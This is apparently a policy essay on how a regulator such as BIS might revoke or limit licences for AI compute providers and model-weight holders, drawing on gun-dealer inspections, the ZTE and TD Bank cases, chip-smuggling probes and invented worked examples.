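*Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*, part of a 2024 ATF report, draws on a survey of ATF agents about closed trafficking investigations that began between 2017 and 2021. The agents could identify how the guns were trafficked in 8,373 cases. Dealers had trafficked guns in 136 of these, or 1.6%, compared with almost 9% in ATF's 2000 report. ATF suggested that better screening, regulation or business practices might explain the fall, but cautioned that the two reports used different methods and data. The survey also covers only investigations that ATF chose to open, so it can't reveal dealers whom nobody suspected.

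Even so, trafficking by dealers seems to be much rarer than bad paperwork. The 136 cases in five years amount to roughly one for every 960 of the about 131,000 licence holders. ATF found violations in about one in five inspections in fiscal 2023, according to Smoking Gun's *ATF Found Violations in One in Five Gun Dealer Inspections*. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because ATF doesn't inspect every dealer or detect every trafficker. But unless it misses nearly all traffickers, most dealers with violations can't be trafficking guns.

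Guns can also reach criminals through a dealer who isn't trafficking them. Straw purchasing occurred in 39.5% of the cases. A straw purchaser gives the dealer a complete form with a false statement about who the gun is for, so the dealer's records can look perfect. A compute provider's records could look just as good if a customer hid its Chinese owner.

Guns stolen from dealers appeared in 17.3% of cases, more than ten times the share that involved trafficking by dealers. A shop that doesn't know what it has in stock may not notice a theft, so a careless dealer can make diversion easier without taking part in it. Poor records are a reason to make the dealer fix its stock book, but not to assume that it is selling guns to criminals.

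### Why nobody has measured the link

No published study seems to test whether a dealer's record-keeping violations predict diversion of its guns. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Risk-Based Inspection* (2023) found that ATF had not evaluated whether the risk indicators it uses to choose dealers for inspection were valid. The inspector general recommended checking them against inspection results, but ATF had not finished this by the end of February 2024.

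In 2001, an ATF official told Treasury OIG that the agency assumed its inspections were effective but had not measured their effect, and that it had failed to get funding to study the question. ATF then adopted a measure of how inspections affect violent crime, which compared the number of violations found at a follow-up inspection with the number found before. This would show whether dealers kept better records after an inspection, but not whether fewer of their guns reached criminals.

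Other research doesn't test whether poor records predict diversion. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* (2021) compares state gun laws with the movement of traced guns over eight years, but it can't establish cause and doesn't cover individual dealers' records. Brady, a gun-safety group, has built a tool to direct state and local inspectors to dealers who are probably breaking the law. Even if the tool is accurate, a dealer who breaks the law isn't necessarily diverting guns.

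ATF's existing data would make it hard to study properly whether poor records predict diversion. Tracing depends on the dealer's records, and ATF could identify the first buyer in only about 40% of requests at the time of the 2000 report. If a dealer can't say who bought a gun, ATF may never discover that one customer bought twenty of them for resale. Poor records can therefore hide diversion, which would make the link between the two look weaker than it is.

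Investigators can also make the link between poor records and diversion look stronger than it is. If they suspect a dealer of trafficking, they will probably search its files more thoroughly than an ordinary shop's, and so find more errors.

Violation counts also depend on the inspector. DOJ OIG concluded in 2004 that ATF's inspections varied in quality. Hausman, writing in the trade press, reported from the same review that inspectors took an average of 47 minutes to find each violation in Dallas and over seven hours in Los Angeles. Worse record-keeping by Dallas dealers may explain part of this difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

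Most of the violations that ATF found in 2011 were paperwork errors such as unsigned or undated forms, according to Security Magazine. An unsigned form is probably weak evidence of diversion, but a large number of missing guns is much more worrying. *Lost and Stolen Guns from Gun Dealers* (Center for American Progress, 2013) reports that in 2003 ATF found 677 guns missing from a shop in Athens, Georgia, with no record of their sale.

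Yet many guns that seem to be missing have only been recorded wrongly. During inspections in 1999, ATF initially listed 21,000 guns as missing, but only 5,700 were still missing after inspectors checked the stock against the records. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent losses were therefore errors that inspectors could correct. The rest might have been thefts, bad records or illegal sales.

Falsified records are more suspicious than forgotten ones, because people usually have a reason to falsify them. ATF revoked the licence of a Virginia dealer who had falsified documents to mislead investigators and "conceal missing firearms", according to the revocation report quoted in Smoking Gun's *ATF Sheds More Light on Gun Dealer Inspections*. One case can't show how often falsification accompanies diversion, but it shows why an inspector should treat an invented sales record differently from a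 forgotten one.

### Megaspeed and other chip cases

There is even less evidence about AI chips. In mid-November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. The departments don't usually comment on open investigations but said disclosure was in the public interest, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos oficializa la investigación contra Megaspeed por el presunto desvío* (2026).

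According to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*, the departments said Commerce found suspicious activity in 2024 while monitoring possible chip diversion. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials checked how Megaspeed was using the chips and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.

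In this account, the departments do not accuse Megaspeed of keeping false or incomplete records, and they do not say what the site check found. The investigation seems to have started from monitoring, not from a missed filing or a gap in a customer file. The records that investigators later requested belonged to Nvidia. This supports requiring suppliers to keep their own copies of important information, as the November 2026 rule does, because investigators can then compare those copies with the operator's files or use them if the operator's files are missing.

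Megaspeed may have done nothing illegal. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement announced no charges against the company. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and Nvidia has argued that Commerce gave it permission to ship the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If Commerce did give permission, its files should show what it allowed. Until a court decides the case or Megaspeed admits a violation, nobody can count it as an example of diversion.

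Deception is clearer in a case from December 2025. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* reports that the Justice Department detained two men accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, and that the owner of a Houston company had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors alleged that the network had used false labels. In the Cadence settlement, the customer appeared under an alias.

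Prosecuted cases often involve deception, which helps prosecutors prove intent. Diverters who told no obvious lies are less likely to appear in court. The departments say that 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. Even if all 17 had falsified records, this would not show how often licence holders who divert nothing also falsify them, and a regulator needs to know that before it can treat false records as evidence of diversion.

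### Why a common lapse is weak evidence

Suppose a regulator has licensed 1,000 compute providers and 20 of them are diverting computing power. Of those 20, 18 have record-keeping lapses and 10 have falsified records. Of the 980 providers that aren't diverting, 294 have lapses and 5 have falsified records. All these numbers are invented.

| Sign (invented numbers) | Found among 20 diverters | Found among 980 others | Share of providers with the sign that divert |
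|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping lapses | 18 | 294 | 18 of 312, or about 6% |
| Falsified records | 10 | 5 | 10 of 15, or about 67% |

Although 90% of diverters have record-keeping lapses, about 94% of the providers with lapses are not diverting. Honest providers outnumber diverters by 49 to 1, so the fairly small share of them with lapses is still a much larger group than the diverters.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial odds by how many times as common a sign is among diverters as among other providers. The initial odds of diversion are 1 to 49. Lapses are three times as common among diverters (90% against 30%), which raises the odds to 3 to 49, or about 6%. Falsified records are 98 times as common (50% against about 0.5%), which raises the odds to 98 to 49, or 2 to 1. With these initial odds, a sign makes diversion more likely than not only if it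 is more than 49 times as common among diverters.

Lapses are still useful for choosing whom to inspect. Inspecting the 312 providers with lapses would reach 18 of the 20 diverters, compared with about six if the regulator chose 312 providers at random. ATF's targeted inspections took about 60 to 100 hours each in 1999. At 80 hours each, inspecting the 312 would take about 25,000 hours, compared with 80,000 for all 1,000 providers.

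Revoking all 312 licences would stop 18 diverters but shut down 294 honest providers, or about 16 for each diverter. Inspecting an honest provider takes up some staff time, while revoking its licence may put it out of business, so the regulator needs much better evidence to revoke than to inspect.

If the regulator instead revoked only the licences of the 15 providers with falsified records, it would stop 10 diverters. The other five providers weren't diverting, but revoking their licences may still be justified because they falsified their records. The regulator would have to catch the remaining 10 diverters by inspection.

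The 6% figure means that a regulator should not defend a revocation for record-keeping lapses by claiming that the provider is probably a diverter. The regulator can still argue that missing records are themselves a danger.

### What could change the figures

If 100 of the 1,000 providers were diverting and lapses were as common in each group as before, 90 of the 360 providers with lapses would be diverters. Three-quarters of revocations for lapses would still be of honest providers' licences.

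The figure for falsification depends heavily on inspectors correctly identifying who lied. Suppose they mistake innocent errors for falsification at another 15 honest providers. Only 10 of the 30 providers with supposedly falsified records would then be diverters, and the figure would drop from 67% to 33%. A regulator that wants to revoke licences for falsification should therefore have to show that somebody knew the record was false.

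Lapses that persist after a warning can be better evidence of diversion. Suppose the regulator warns all 312 providers and gives them 60 days to produce the missing records. If 12 of the 18 diverters still fail to produce them, but only 10 of the 294 honest providers do, then 12 of the 22 providers still missing records are diverters, or about 55%. This is a reason to warn providers first, provided the regulator can limit the danger while it waits.

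Diverters also have a strong reason to tidy their records if they learn that the regulator inspects only providers with untidy ones. If 15 of the 18 diverters with lapses did so, and nothing changed at the honest providers, only 3 of the 297 providers still showing lapses would be diverting. That is about 1%, half the rate among all providers, so the regulator would be inspecting the wrong group. It would need to keep inspecting some providers at random to notice the change.

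### Replacing the invented numbers

Random inspections would also help estimate how many licence holders divert. BIS could choose data centres by lottery, count their chips and compare customer files with how customers used the machines. ATF's random sample in 1998 was similar but measured violations instead of diversion. BIS would need to inspect many data centres or combine several years of results. For example, if 20 of 1,000 providers were diverting, a random sample of 100 would contain only two on average and would have about a 12% chance of containing none.

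BIS would also have to grade every provider's records by the same standard, ideally before its inspectors know which providers are under suspicion. The inspectors should record late, wrong and missing entries separately from falsified ones, and note how much computing power each gap covers. The supplier reports required by the November 2026 rule could provide some of this information, since BIS will see which ones arrive late or incomplete.

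Finally, BIS would need evidence of diversion that doesn't come from the provider's own files, because otherwise a provider that destroyed its logs might count as honest. This evidence could include chips found where they shouldn't be, records held by suppliers or customers, admissions in settlements, and court findings. Since investigations can take years, BIS would have to keep the first inspection results and later compare them with what it learned about each provider, including those that passed inspection.

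## Whether a regulator can afford to revoke a large provider's licence

Even when BIS can prove diversion, it may hesitate to revoke the licence of a provider on which thousands of innocent customers depend. The provider's managers know this, and some may take more risks because of it. Revocation would ruin the company, but it may deter managers less than a fine they expect the company to pay.

### How concentrated the market is

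Amazon Web Services had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each and CoreWeave, which specialises in AI computing, at 2%. These figures cover all rented computing, and AI services make up only about a third of it. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) reports that newer AI-focused providers had 5% of the whole market early in the year but a substantially larger share of its AI segments.

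AI developers depend on these companies too. In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave as examples OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. If Microsoft had lost the use of its chips that year, ChatGPT users would probably have noticed, though they had no say in how Microsoft screened its customers. Heim and colleagues also want providers to help enforce AI rules by refusing service to unlicensed developers. A regulator that closed a large provider would lose that help, and some of the provider's customers might move to countries with weaker rules.

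If all of AWS's customers had to leave, the other providers would need about 35% more capacity to serve them (26 ÷ 74), assuming that revenue is a fair guide to capacity. At the past year's growth rate of 55%, adding that much would take about eight months, and none of the new capacity could go to the providers' existing customers. At that rate, they could take on CoreWeave's customers in about two and a half weeks. Many AWS customers have also committed to purchases well in advance. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026) puts AWS's backlog at $244 billion at the end of 2025, more than five times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

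Under today's rules, a large provider that lost an export licence for a single overseas data centre could keep serving most of its customers. A denial order, or the loss of a future licence to operate at all, would disrupt service to far more of them.

### The expected cost of a threat

A company thinking of breaking a rule can estimate what the penalty is worth by multiplying three numbers:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance that the regulator then imposes the penalty × size of the penalty

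The table assumes a 20% chance of detection. All its numbers are invented.

| Penalty | Size | Chance of imposition after detection | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | $10 billion | 1% | $20 million |
| Fine | $500 million | 90% | $90 million |
| One-year ban on new chips | $2 billion | 40% | $160 million |
| Revocation with a tested plan for moving customers | $10 billion | 10% | $200 million |

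The threat of revocation deters the company as much as a guaranteed cost of $20 million would, compared with $90 million for the threat of the much smaller fine. Revocation would deter more than the fine only if the company thought there was more than a 4.5% chance that BIS would go through with it. Making the penalty larger might not help, since a regulator that won't impose a $10 billion loss is even less likely to impose a $20 billion one.

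A provider can also make revocation less likely by making its customers' software hard to move to another provider. Revocation would then harm those customers more, so the regulator would be more reluctant to revoke the licence. Providers already have ordinary commercial reasons to make switching hard.

The formula leaves out a good deal. A cautious board may give a 1% chance of ruin more weight than the formula does. The people who break the rule may also not be the ones who would bear the loss, which seems to have mattered at ZTE.

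### ZTE's ban lasted 89 days

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone networks and handsets, relied on American companies for an estimated 25 to 30% of its components, according to JD Supra. Between 2010 and 2016 it shipped $32 million of American network equipment to Iran and made 283 shipments of phones to North Korea, according to TRT World's *US fines China's ZTE $1.2B for violating Iran, DPRK sanctions*. The company settled with the US government in March 2017.

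ZTE pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and admitted 380 export violations, 96 of which involved obstructing the investigation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. ZTE had set up a team to destroy or sanitise records of its recent business with Iran, and each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000 for talking. The settlement came to $1.19 billion, of which ZTE paid $892 million. BIS suspended the other $300 million and a seven-year denial order for seven years, on conditions that included committing no further violations and answering BIS's questions truthfully.

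ZTE had told the government in two letters, one before the settlement and one after, that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees for their part in the violations. BIS asked for details in February 2018, and ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described. All but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid reprimanding some staff and cutting their bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken foolish risks throughout the investigation. It reasoned that if paying $892 million had not made the company truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to. On 15 April 2018, BIS activated the denial order for the full seven years.

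ZTE's question was a good one, though a poor defence. Perhaps its managers thought that BIS would never check, or would never carry out the threat. Or perhaps nobody weighed the company's survival against the bonuses, because the people who paid them weren't thinking about export law. In that case, a larger threat would probably have made little difference.

In May, ZTE announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Reuters, *China's ZTE Corp says main business operations cease due to US ban*). The company employed 70,000 people in China (WSKG, *China's ZTE To Pay $1 Billion Fine To Settle U.S. Trade Case*). *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*, a law-firm alert, describes far-reaching effects on network operators and owners of ZTE phones around the world.

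President Trump then wrote on Twitter that China was losing too many jobs and that he had told the Commerce Department to sort it out. TRT World's *White House has deal to lift sanctions on China's ZTE* reports that he described easing the penalty as a favour to China's president, Xi Jinping, while officials insisted the case was unrelated to the trade talks then under way. Senators from both parties objected.

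Under a new settlement in June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. It also had to replace the entire board and senior leadership of both ZTE companies and accept, for ten years, a team of compliance coordinators chosen by and answerable to BIS (Thompson Hine, 2018). BIS imposed a new ten-year denial order but suspended it. Once ZTE had paid, BIS lifted the ban on 13 July (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018*, 2018).

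BIS imposed a penalty that stopped a large company's business, which is some evidence against the view that it never would. But the government backed down within three months. A provider that saw this might expect BIS to activate a denial order but doubt that the order would last.

The threat was still useful, because ZTE probably wouldn't have let BIS choose its compliance team if its business had been running. Wilbur Ross, then the Commerce Secretary, argued that the settlement would deter other companies because it had brought ZTE to its knees. Nobody can check that claim, because there is no record of violations that companies decided not to commit.

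The case is also a poor guide to how BIS would treat an American provider. Much of the harm fell on workers in China, and the US government had trade talks to consider. If AWS lost its chips, American hospitals and software companies would be among those complaining, and BIS would find it harder to start revoking its licence.

### TD Bank kept its charter

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One network gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, and the bank's reports on that network's large cash deposits failed to identify who was making them. Regulators and the bank's own auditors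 had warned about the monitoring for years, but senior executives insisted that the budget not rise.

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering, and its American holding company pleaded guilty to related offences. They agreed to pay almost $1.9 billion in criminal penalties and to accept an outside monitor for three years. ASIS's *TD Bank Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering Conspiracy* puts the total across all agencies at more than $3.09 billion. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, also capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks at their September 2024 level, about $434 billion.

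The Comptroller has the power to end a bank's charter for such crimes. Under 12 U.S.C. 93(d), in the US Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, a national bank's conviction under either of two money-laundering sections obliges the Comptroller to announce an intention to end the charter and to schedule a hearing. After a conviction for certain Bank Secrecy Act offences, the Comptroller may do the same but need not. Before ending a charter, the Comptroller must consider

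- how far directors or senior executives knew of the offence or took part in it,
- how far it happened despite policies designed to prevent it,
- whether the bank fully cooperated with investigators,
- what controls it has added since, and
- whether the local community would still have adequate banking services.

It isn't clear that either of TD's pleas met the conditions for this procedure. The bank pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024). A conviction under the main money-laundering section's own conspiracy clause would have required a hearing. Read literally, the statute does not cover a conviction under the general federal conspiracy law, even if the conspirators aimed to launder money. It also does not cover a holding company that is not itself a national bank.

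Prosecutors can therefore protect a bank's charter by choosing which charge to bring and against whom, whether or not that was their reason here. If a compute statute tied revocation to particular convictions, a large provider's lawyers would bargain hard over the wording of the plea. Congress could avoid this by tying revocation to conduct that the provider admits or a court finds proved.

TD's case shows that a large licence holder can commit serious crimes for years and keep its licence, but it doesn't prove that officials were afraid to close the bank. TD might also have kept its charter after a hearing on the five factors, because it had cooperated enough to get a 20% reduction in its criminal penalty and had begun to repair its controls. A growth limit is also a heavy penalty for a bank whose executives had put growth ahead of compliance.

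### Revoking part of a licence

Suppose a provider has forty data centres in Asia, and its site in Thailand has let a restricted company use more computing power than its licence allows. BIS could revoke the licence for the Thai site alone, since it already has the power to revoke export licences in part. If the sites are equal in size, the other thirty-nine would need only about 2.6% more capacity to take in the Thai site's innocent customers. So even if BIS would never close all forty sites, it could credibly threaten to close one.

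But the provider could move the restricted company's work over the network to Singapore, so BIS would also have to bar that company from every site. Closing one site is also the wrong remedy if head office told all forty sites to skip their ownership checks.

BIS could also revoke the provider's permission to serve restricted companies while letting it serve everyone else. This stops the dangerous activity more directly than closing a building, but it fails if a restricted company has hidden its ownership. A provider with poor ownership records couldn't carry out the order reliably. BIS could instead let such a provider serve only customers whose owners it has verified. Innocent customers could then keep their service by producing ownership documents.

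### Stopping growth

A growth limit lets current customers stay while the provider loses future business. BIS could refuse the provider any new chips until an auditor confirms that its ownership checks work. Existing data centres that miss the 17 February 2027 deadline for a licence already face a similar limit.

A cap on growth would hurt a compute provider more quickly than a bank. If the market grew by another 55% in a year while a provider with a 26% share didn't grow, its share would fall to about 17%. A regulator can also keep a cap in place for a long time, because it doesn't force existing customers to leave. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It kept the cap in place for more than seven years.

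The limit would have to cover total processing performance (TPP). If BIS counted only chips, the provider could keep growing by replacing old ones with more powerful ones. Even then, the limit wouldn't affect chips already installed, so a restricted customer halfway through training a model could finish it. BIS would need to combine the limit with an order to cut off that customer.

### Suspended orders, monitors and managers

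A suspended denial order doesn't affect customers as long as the provider keeps to its conditions. BIS might give the operator of the forty sites six months to complete its ownership checks, and activate the order if the operator missed the deadline. But the provider may still doubt that BIS would activate it.

BIS could make activation easier by announcing smaller steps in advance. For example, it might close one site after a first missed deadline and stop new chips for all sites after a second. ZTE's 2018 settlement has some of this flexibility, since BIS may collect all or part of the escrowed $400 million. Taking money from escrow is also easier than collecting a fine from a company abroad.

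A monitor raises the chance that BIS will detect a violation. At the operator with forty sites, a monitor could compare customer files with access logs and report any gaps to BIS. In the earlier example, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 60% would triple the fine's expected cost, to $270 million.

How well a monitor works depends largely on what it can see and whom it answers to. Compliance Week's *The ZTE Department of Commerce Monitor* describes two monitoring arrangements at ZTE. A court appointed the first monitor under the 2017 plea, but ZTE admitted its letters were false only after BIS itself had asked about the employees. Commerce chose the second team and promised its coordinator "unprecedented access across the company" (US Department of Commerce, 2018). A monitor at a data centre might have access to every company file and still be unable to tell what a customer's code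 was doing.

BIS could also require the provider to remove the managers responsible, which would penalise the people who made the decision without disconnecting customers. This would address the problem at ZTE, where staff kept their bonuses while the company took the risk. For a foreign provider, BIS would probably need the company's agreement, which it could make a condition of suspending a denial order. But new managers won't help much if the owners give them the same sales targets and small compliance budget. TD's problem was largely its frozen compliance budget, and a new compliance chief might have done no better with it.

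### Moving the customers elsewhere

If BIS has to revoke the whole licence, it can do so in stages. On the first day, the provider would cut off the customers involved in the violation and stop taking new ones. The remaining customers might get 180 days to move their data and models, while a monitor checked that the provider didn't use the time to finish forbidden work. The licence should require a transition plan from the start. The plan should include copies of customer data in a form other providers can use, and agreements with those providers to take customers in an emergency.

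BIS should also test the plan, perhaps by having the provider move a few volunteer customers each year. Some customers will be difficult to move because their software is written for one company's chips, such as Google's. The preparation would be useful even if BIS never revoked a licence, because customers of a bankrupt provider also need a new one. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, expects many of the newer providers to struggle to make a profit, according to TelecomTV.

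For a company the size of AWS, 180 days would be too short unless its rivals had a lot of spare capacity. BIS could instead leave the chips where they are and order the provider to sell its sites to an operator that qualifies for a licence. Banking law allows for this kind of sale, because its rule on ending charters doesn't apply to someone who buys a convicted bank in good faith and not to evade the rule. But the most likely buyers of a very large provider's sites are the other large providers, and a sale to one of them would make the next revocation even harder.

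A wind-down could also let a restricted company that BIS hasn't yet identified keep using the chips for months. If BIS suspects there are more such customers, it could require customers to pass an ownership check within the first few weeks to keep their service.

### Would small providers lose licences where large ones pay fines?

A few gun dealers lost their licences in 2021 and 2022 over errors as minor as a wrong reference number, while TD Bank pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy and kept its charter. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*, Monaco promised to hold corporate wrongdoers accountable "no matter their size or stature". The inequality comes mainly from how officials use their powers, since the statutes mostly treat large and small firms alike. The US Code's *Forfeiture of organization certificate for money laundering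 or cash transaction reporting offenses*, for example, subjects credit unions to nearly the same rule as national banks.

Some leniency toward large providers is defensible. If a small provider's customers can move within days and a large provider's customers would need months, treating the two alike would hurt many more innocent people. But the regulator should look at how hard it would be for customers to move, because size is only a rough guide to that. Under the banking statute, the needs of the local community are a consideration, which might favour the only bank in a remote town over a much larger one with a competitor across the street. The same reasoning could apply to a small data centre that is the only one in its country.

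Partial revocation favours large companies more than necessary. A provider with forty sites can keep operating after losing one, but the Malaysian operator has only one site. BIS should first consider restricting which customers a single-site operator may serve.

Fines also need to increase with a provider's size. AWS took in about $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $500 million a day, so the fine in the earlier example would cost it one day's revenue. The same fine would bankrupt most small providers. Setting fines as a share of revenue, or of the computing power involved, would make the penalty more even.

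Large companies are also better placed to earn leniency. The German technology company Bosch sent Huawei more than $70 million of sensor products and software without the required licences. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $36 million and avoided prosecution, according to the National Law Review's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination*. It had reported the exports itself, hired outside lawyers and added compliance staff. A provider with twenty employees can report a violation as readily as Bosch but can't spend as much on fixing its compliance, so BIS should judge the fix by whether it corrected the weakness that allowed the violation.

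None of this would help a small provider if large ones never lost their licences, however badly they behaved. A large provider that knowingly served a restricted company for years should face closure on the same grounds as a small one, but with more time to move its customers. BIS could also publish its reasons whenever it chooses a fine over revocation. A small provider threatened with closure could then point to a larger one that did the same thing and ask BIS to explain the difference.

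## How each rule would decide six cases about computing power and model weights

Revoking a compute provider's licence is disruptive, but it stops the harm, because a customer can't use chips that the provider has switched off. Revoking a licence to transfer model weights stops only future transfers. Anyone who already has a copy can keep running the model and make more copies. A regulator can therefore correct a mistake about computing power much more easily than a mistake about weights.

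### Cutting off access and recalling weights

Anthropic could cut off its customers quickly in June 2026 because the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed on machines it controlled. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday (Mint, *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*), and Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for everyone (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5 (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, 2026). By 1 July it had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026). If the order was a misunderstanding, as Anthropic claimed, the government could at least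 reverse it within three weeks.

Cutting off chips doesn't undo what a customer has already done with them. White House official Michael Kratsios said in July that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If the chips were in Thailand, revoking the data centre's licence now would leave Moonshot with Kimi K3 but could delay its next model, because chips are hard to replace. The head of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000.

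A regulator that discovers a forbidden training run on day 20 of 100 can still prevent most of it, but it would probably discover a theft of model weights too late to stop it. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

In January 2025, BIS wrote that it was controlling model weights partly because thieves can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly, and because further spread would be difficult to prevent after even one diversion. The thief also saves the cost of training, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. According to the agenda, the thief could strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute it.

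### Checks, security conditions and first breaches

A regulator should therefore do most of its checking before it lets anyone have the weights. BIS planned to refuse licences for weights to most countries unless the applicant could overcome a presumption of refusal. A regulator can take more risks with computing power, provided it can see who is using the chips and switch them off.

Security conditions matter more for weights too, because they can give the holder time to notice a theft. If the machines in the example could send out only one megabyte per second, copying the terabyte would take more than 11 days instead of 13 minutes. But a thief might not use the network. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a holder of weights, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company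 whose chief executive was a co-author. The report also defines five security levels for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists bribery, extortion and attacks through suppliers among the threats, and argues that market forces won't solve the problem alone, which is a good reason to put security conditions in a licence.

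It is less clear how strict those conditions should be. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built data centres at the highest security level, with devices that let data flow in only one direction. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government standards for rooms where officials handle classified intelligence. Few companies could meet such conditions soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies could make some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. In 2025, BIS gave companies eight months longer to meet some of the AI Diffusion Rule's security requirements for weights than to comply with the rest of the rule.

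If a licence demanded the highest level immediately, nearly every holder would be in breach, and officials could revoke any licence they liked. A fairer licence would name a level for each type of model and a date for reaching it. Weights are easier to protect than research know-how because, as another RAND report points out, a company can keep weights in one place, while know-how is spread across code, documents and people.

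Withdrawing a weight licence is most useful before anything has leaked. Suppose an inspector finds the weights of a frontier model on an ordinary office server, and nobody has copied them. A warning with 60 days to fix the problem would leave the weights exposed for that long. The regulator should order the holder to move them that day and suspend the licence until it has done so, even if the breach was careless and the holder's first. For most breaches by compute providers, the regulator can wait longer.

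### Six invented cases

The table applies the four revocation rules to six cases. The first four cases involve the Malaysian data centre with sixty customers. The last two involve companies with licences for model weights. BIS doesn't currently require these licences, so those two cases assume that it requires them again. "Keep" means the holder keeps its licence.

| Case | Willful violations only | Serious record-keeping failures too | Revocation last | Danger without fault | Same result? |
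|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer files three weeks late | Keep | Keep | Keep, perhaps with a warning | Keep | Yes |
| 2. Six months of logs lost and self-reported | Keep | Revocation possible | Keep, with a warning | Keep | No |
| 3. Logs lost again after a warning | Revoke | Revoke | Fine and suspended revocation | Suspend until logging works | No |
| 4. Knowingly false ownership certificate | Revoke if the company shares the manager's knowledge | Revoke | Fine and suspended denial order | Keep, but cut off the customer | No |
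| 5. Deliberate transfer of weights | Revoke | Revoke | Revoke | Revoke | Yes |
| 6. Weights stolen despite full compliance | Keep | Keep | Keep, with stricter conditions | Suspend until the holder closes the gap | No |

### Case 1: late customer files

The Malaysian operator must renew every customer's ownership file once a year. Its compliance officer is in hospital when they fall due, and she finishes all sixty files three weeks late. No customer has changed owner.

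The operator keeps its licence under every rule because the delay hid nothing. Once BIS has the new files, it knows as much as it would have if they had been on time. The closest real model is BIS's penalty guidance, which treats minor violations leniently. Read literally, the explosives statute would allow ATF to revoke a licence over something this small, but supporters of revocation for bad records can limit it to serious failures.

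The delay would matter more if a Chinese company had bought a customer with 1,000 chips just before the files were due. The operator would then have supplied that customer with 16 million TPP, well over the threshold, for three weeks longer than necessary. The operator still wouldn't have broken the rules willfully, but BIS would have good reason to cut off the customer immediately.

### Case 2: lost logs that the operator reports

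In January, a software update stops the operator's system from saving access logs, and the alarm that should have warned its staff also fails. An engineer notices in July. Within a week, the operator repairs the software and tells BIS. The operator still has its ownership files and invoices, but it can't show who used the chips or from where.

The result depends on whether a serious gap in the records is enough on its own to justify revocation. Under the willfulness rule, the operator keeps its licence because nobody there knew about the fault. Under the record-keeping rule, BIS could revoke the licence, because an entire class of records is missing and little else can show whether a customer lent its account to a restricted company. BIS might still decide against revocation, as the judge in Odette Campbell's case did. A regulator that starts with light penalties would send a warning and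 require regular tests. Under the danger rule, the missing months are weak evidence about the risk today, and BIS can now watch the new logs.

The closest real case is Qatalyst Partners. The firm reported its own missing messages and the SEC chose not to fine it, though the SEC had other records to inspect.

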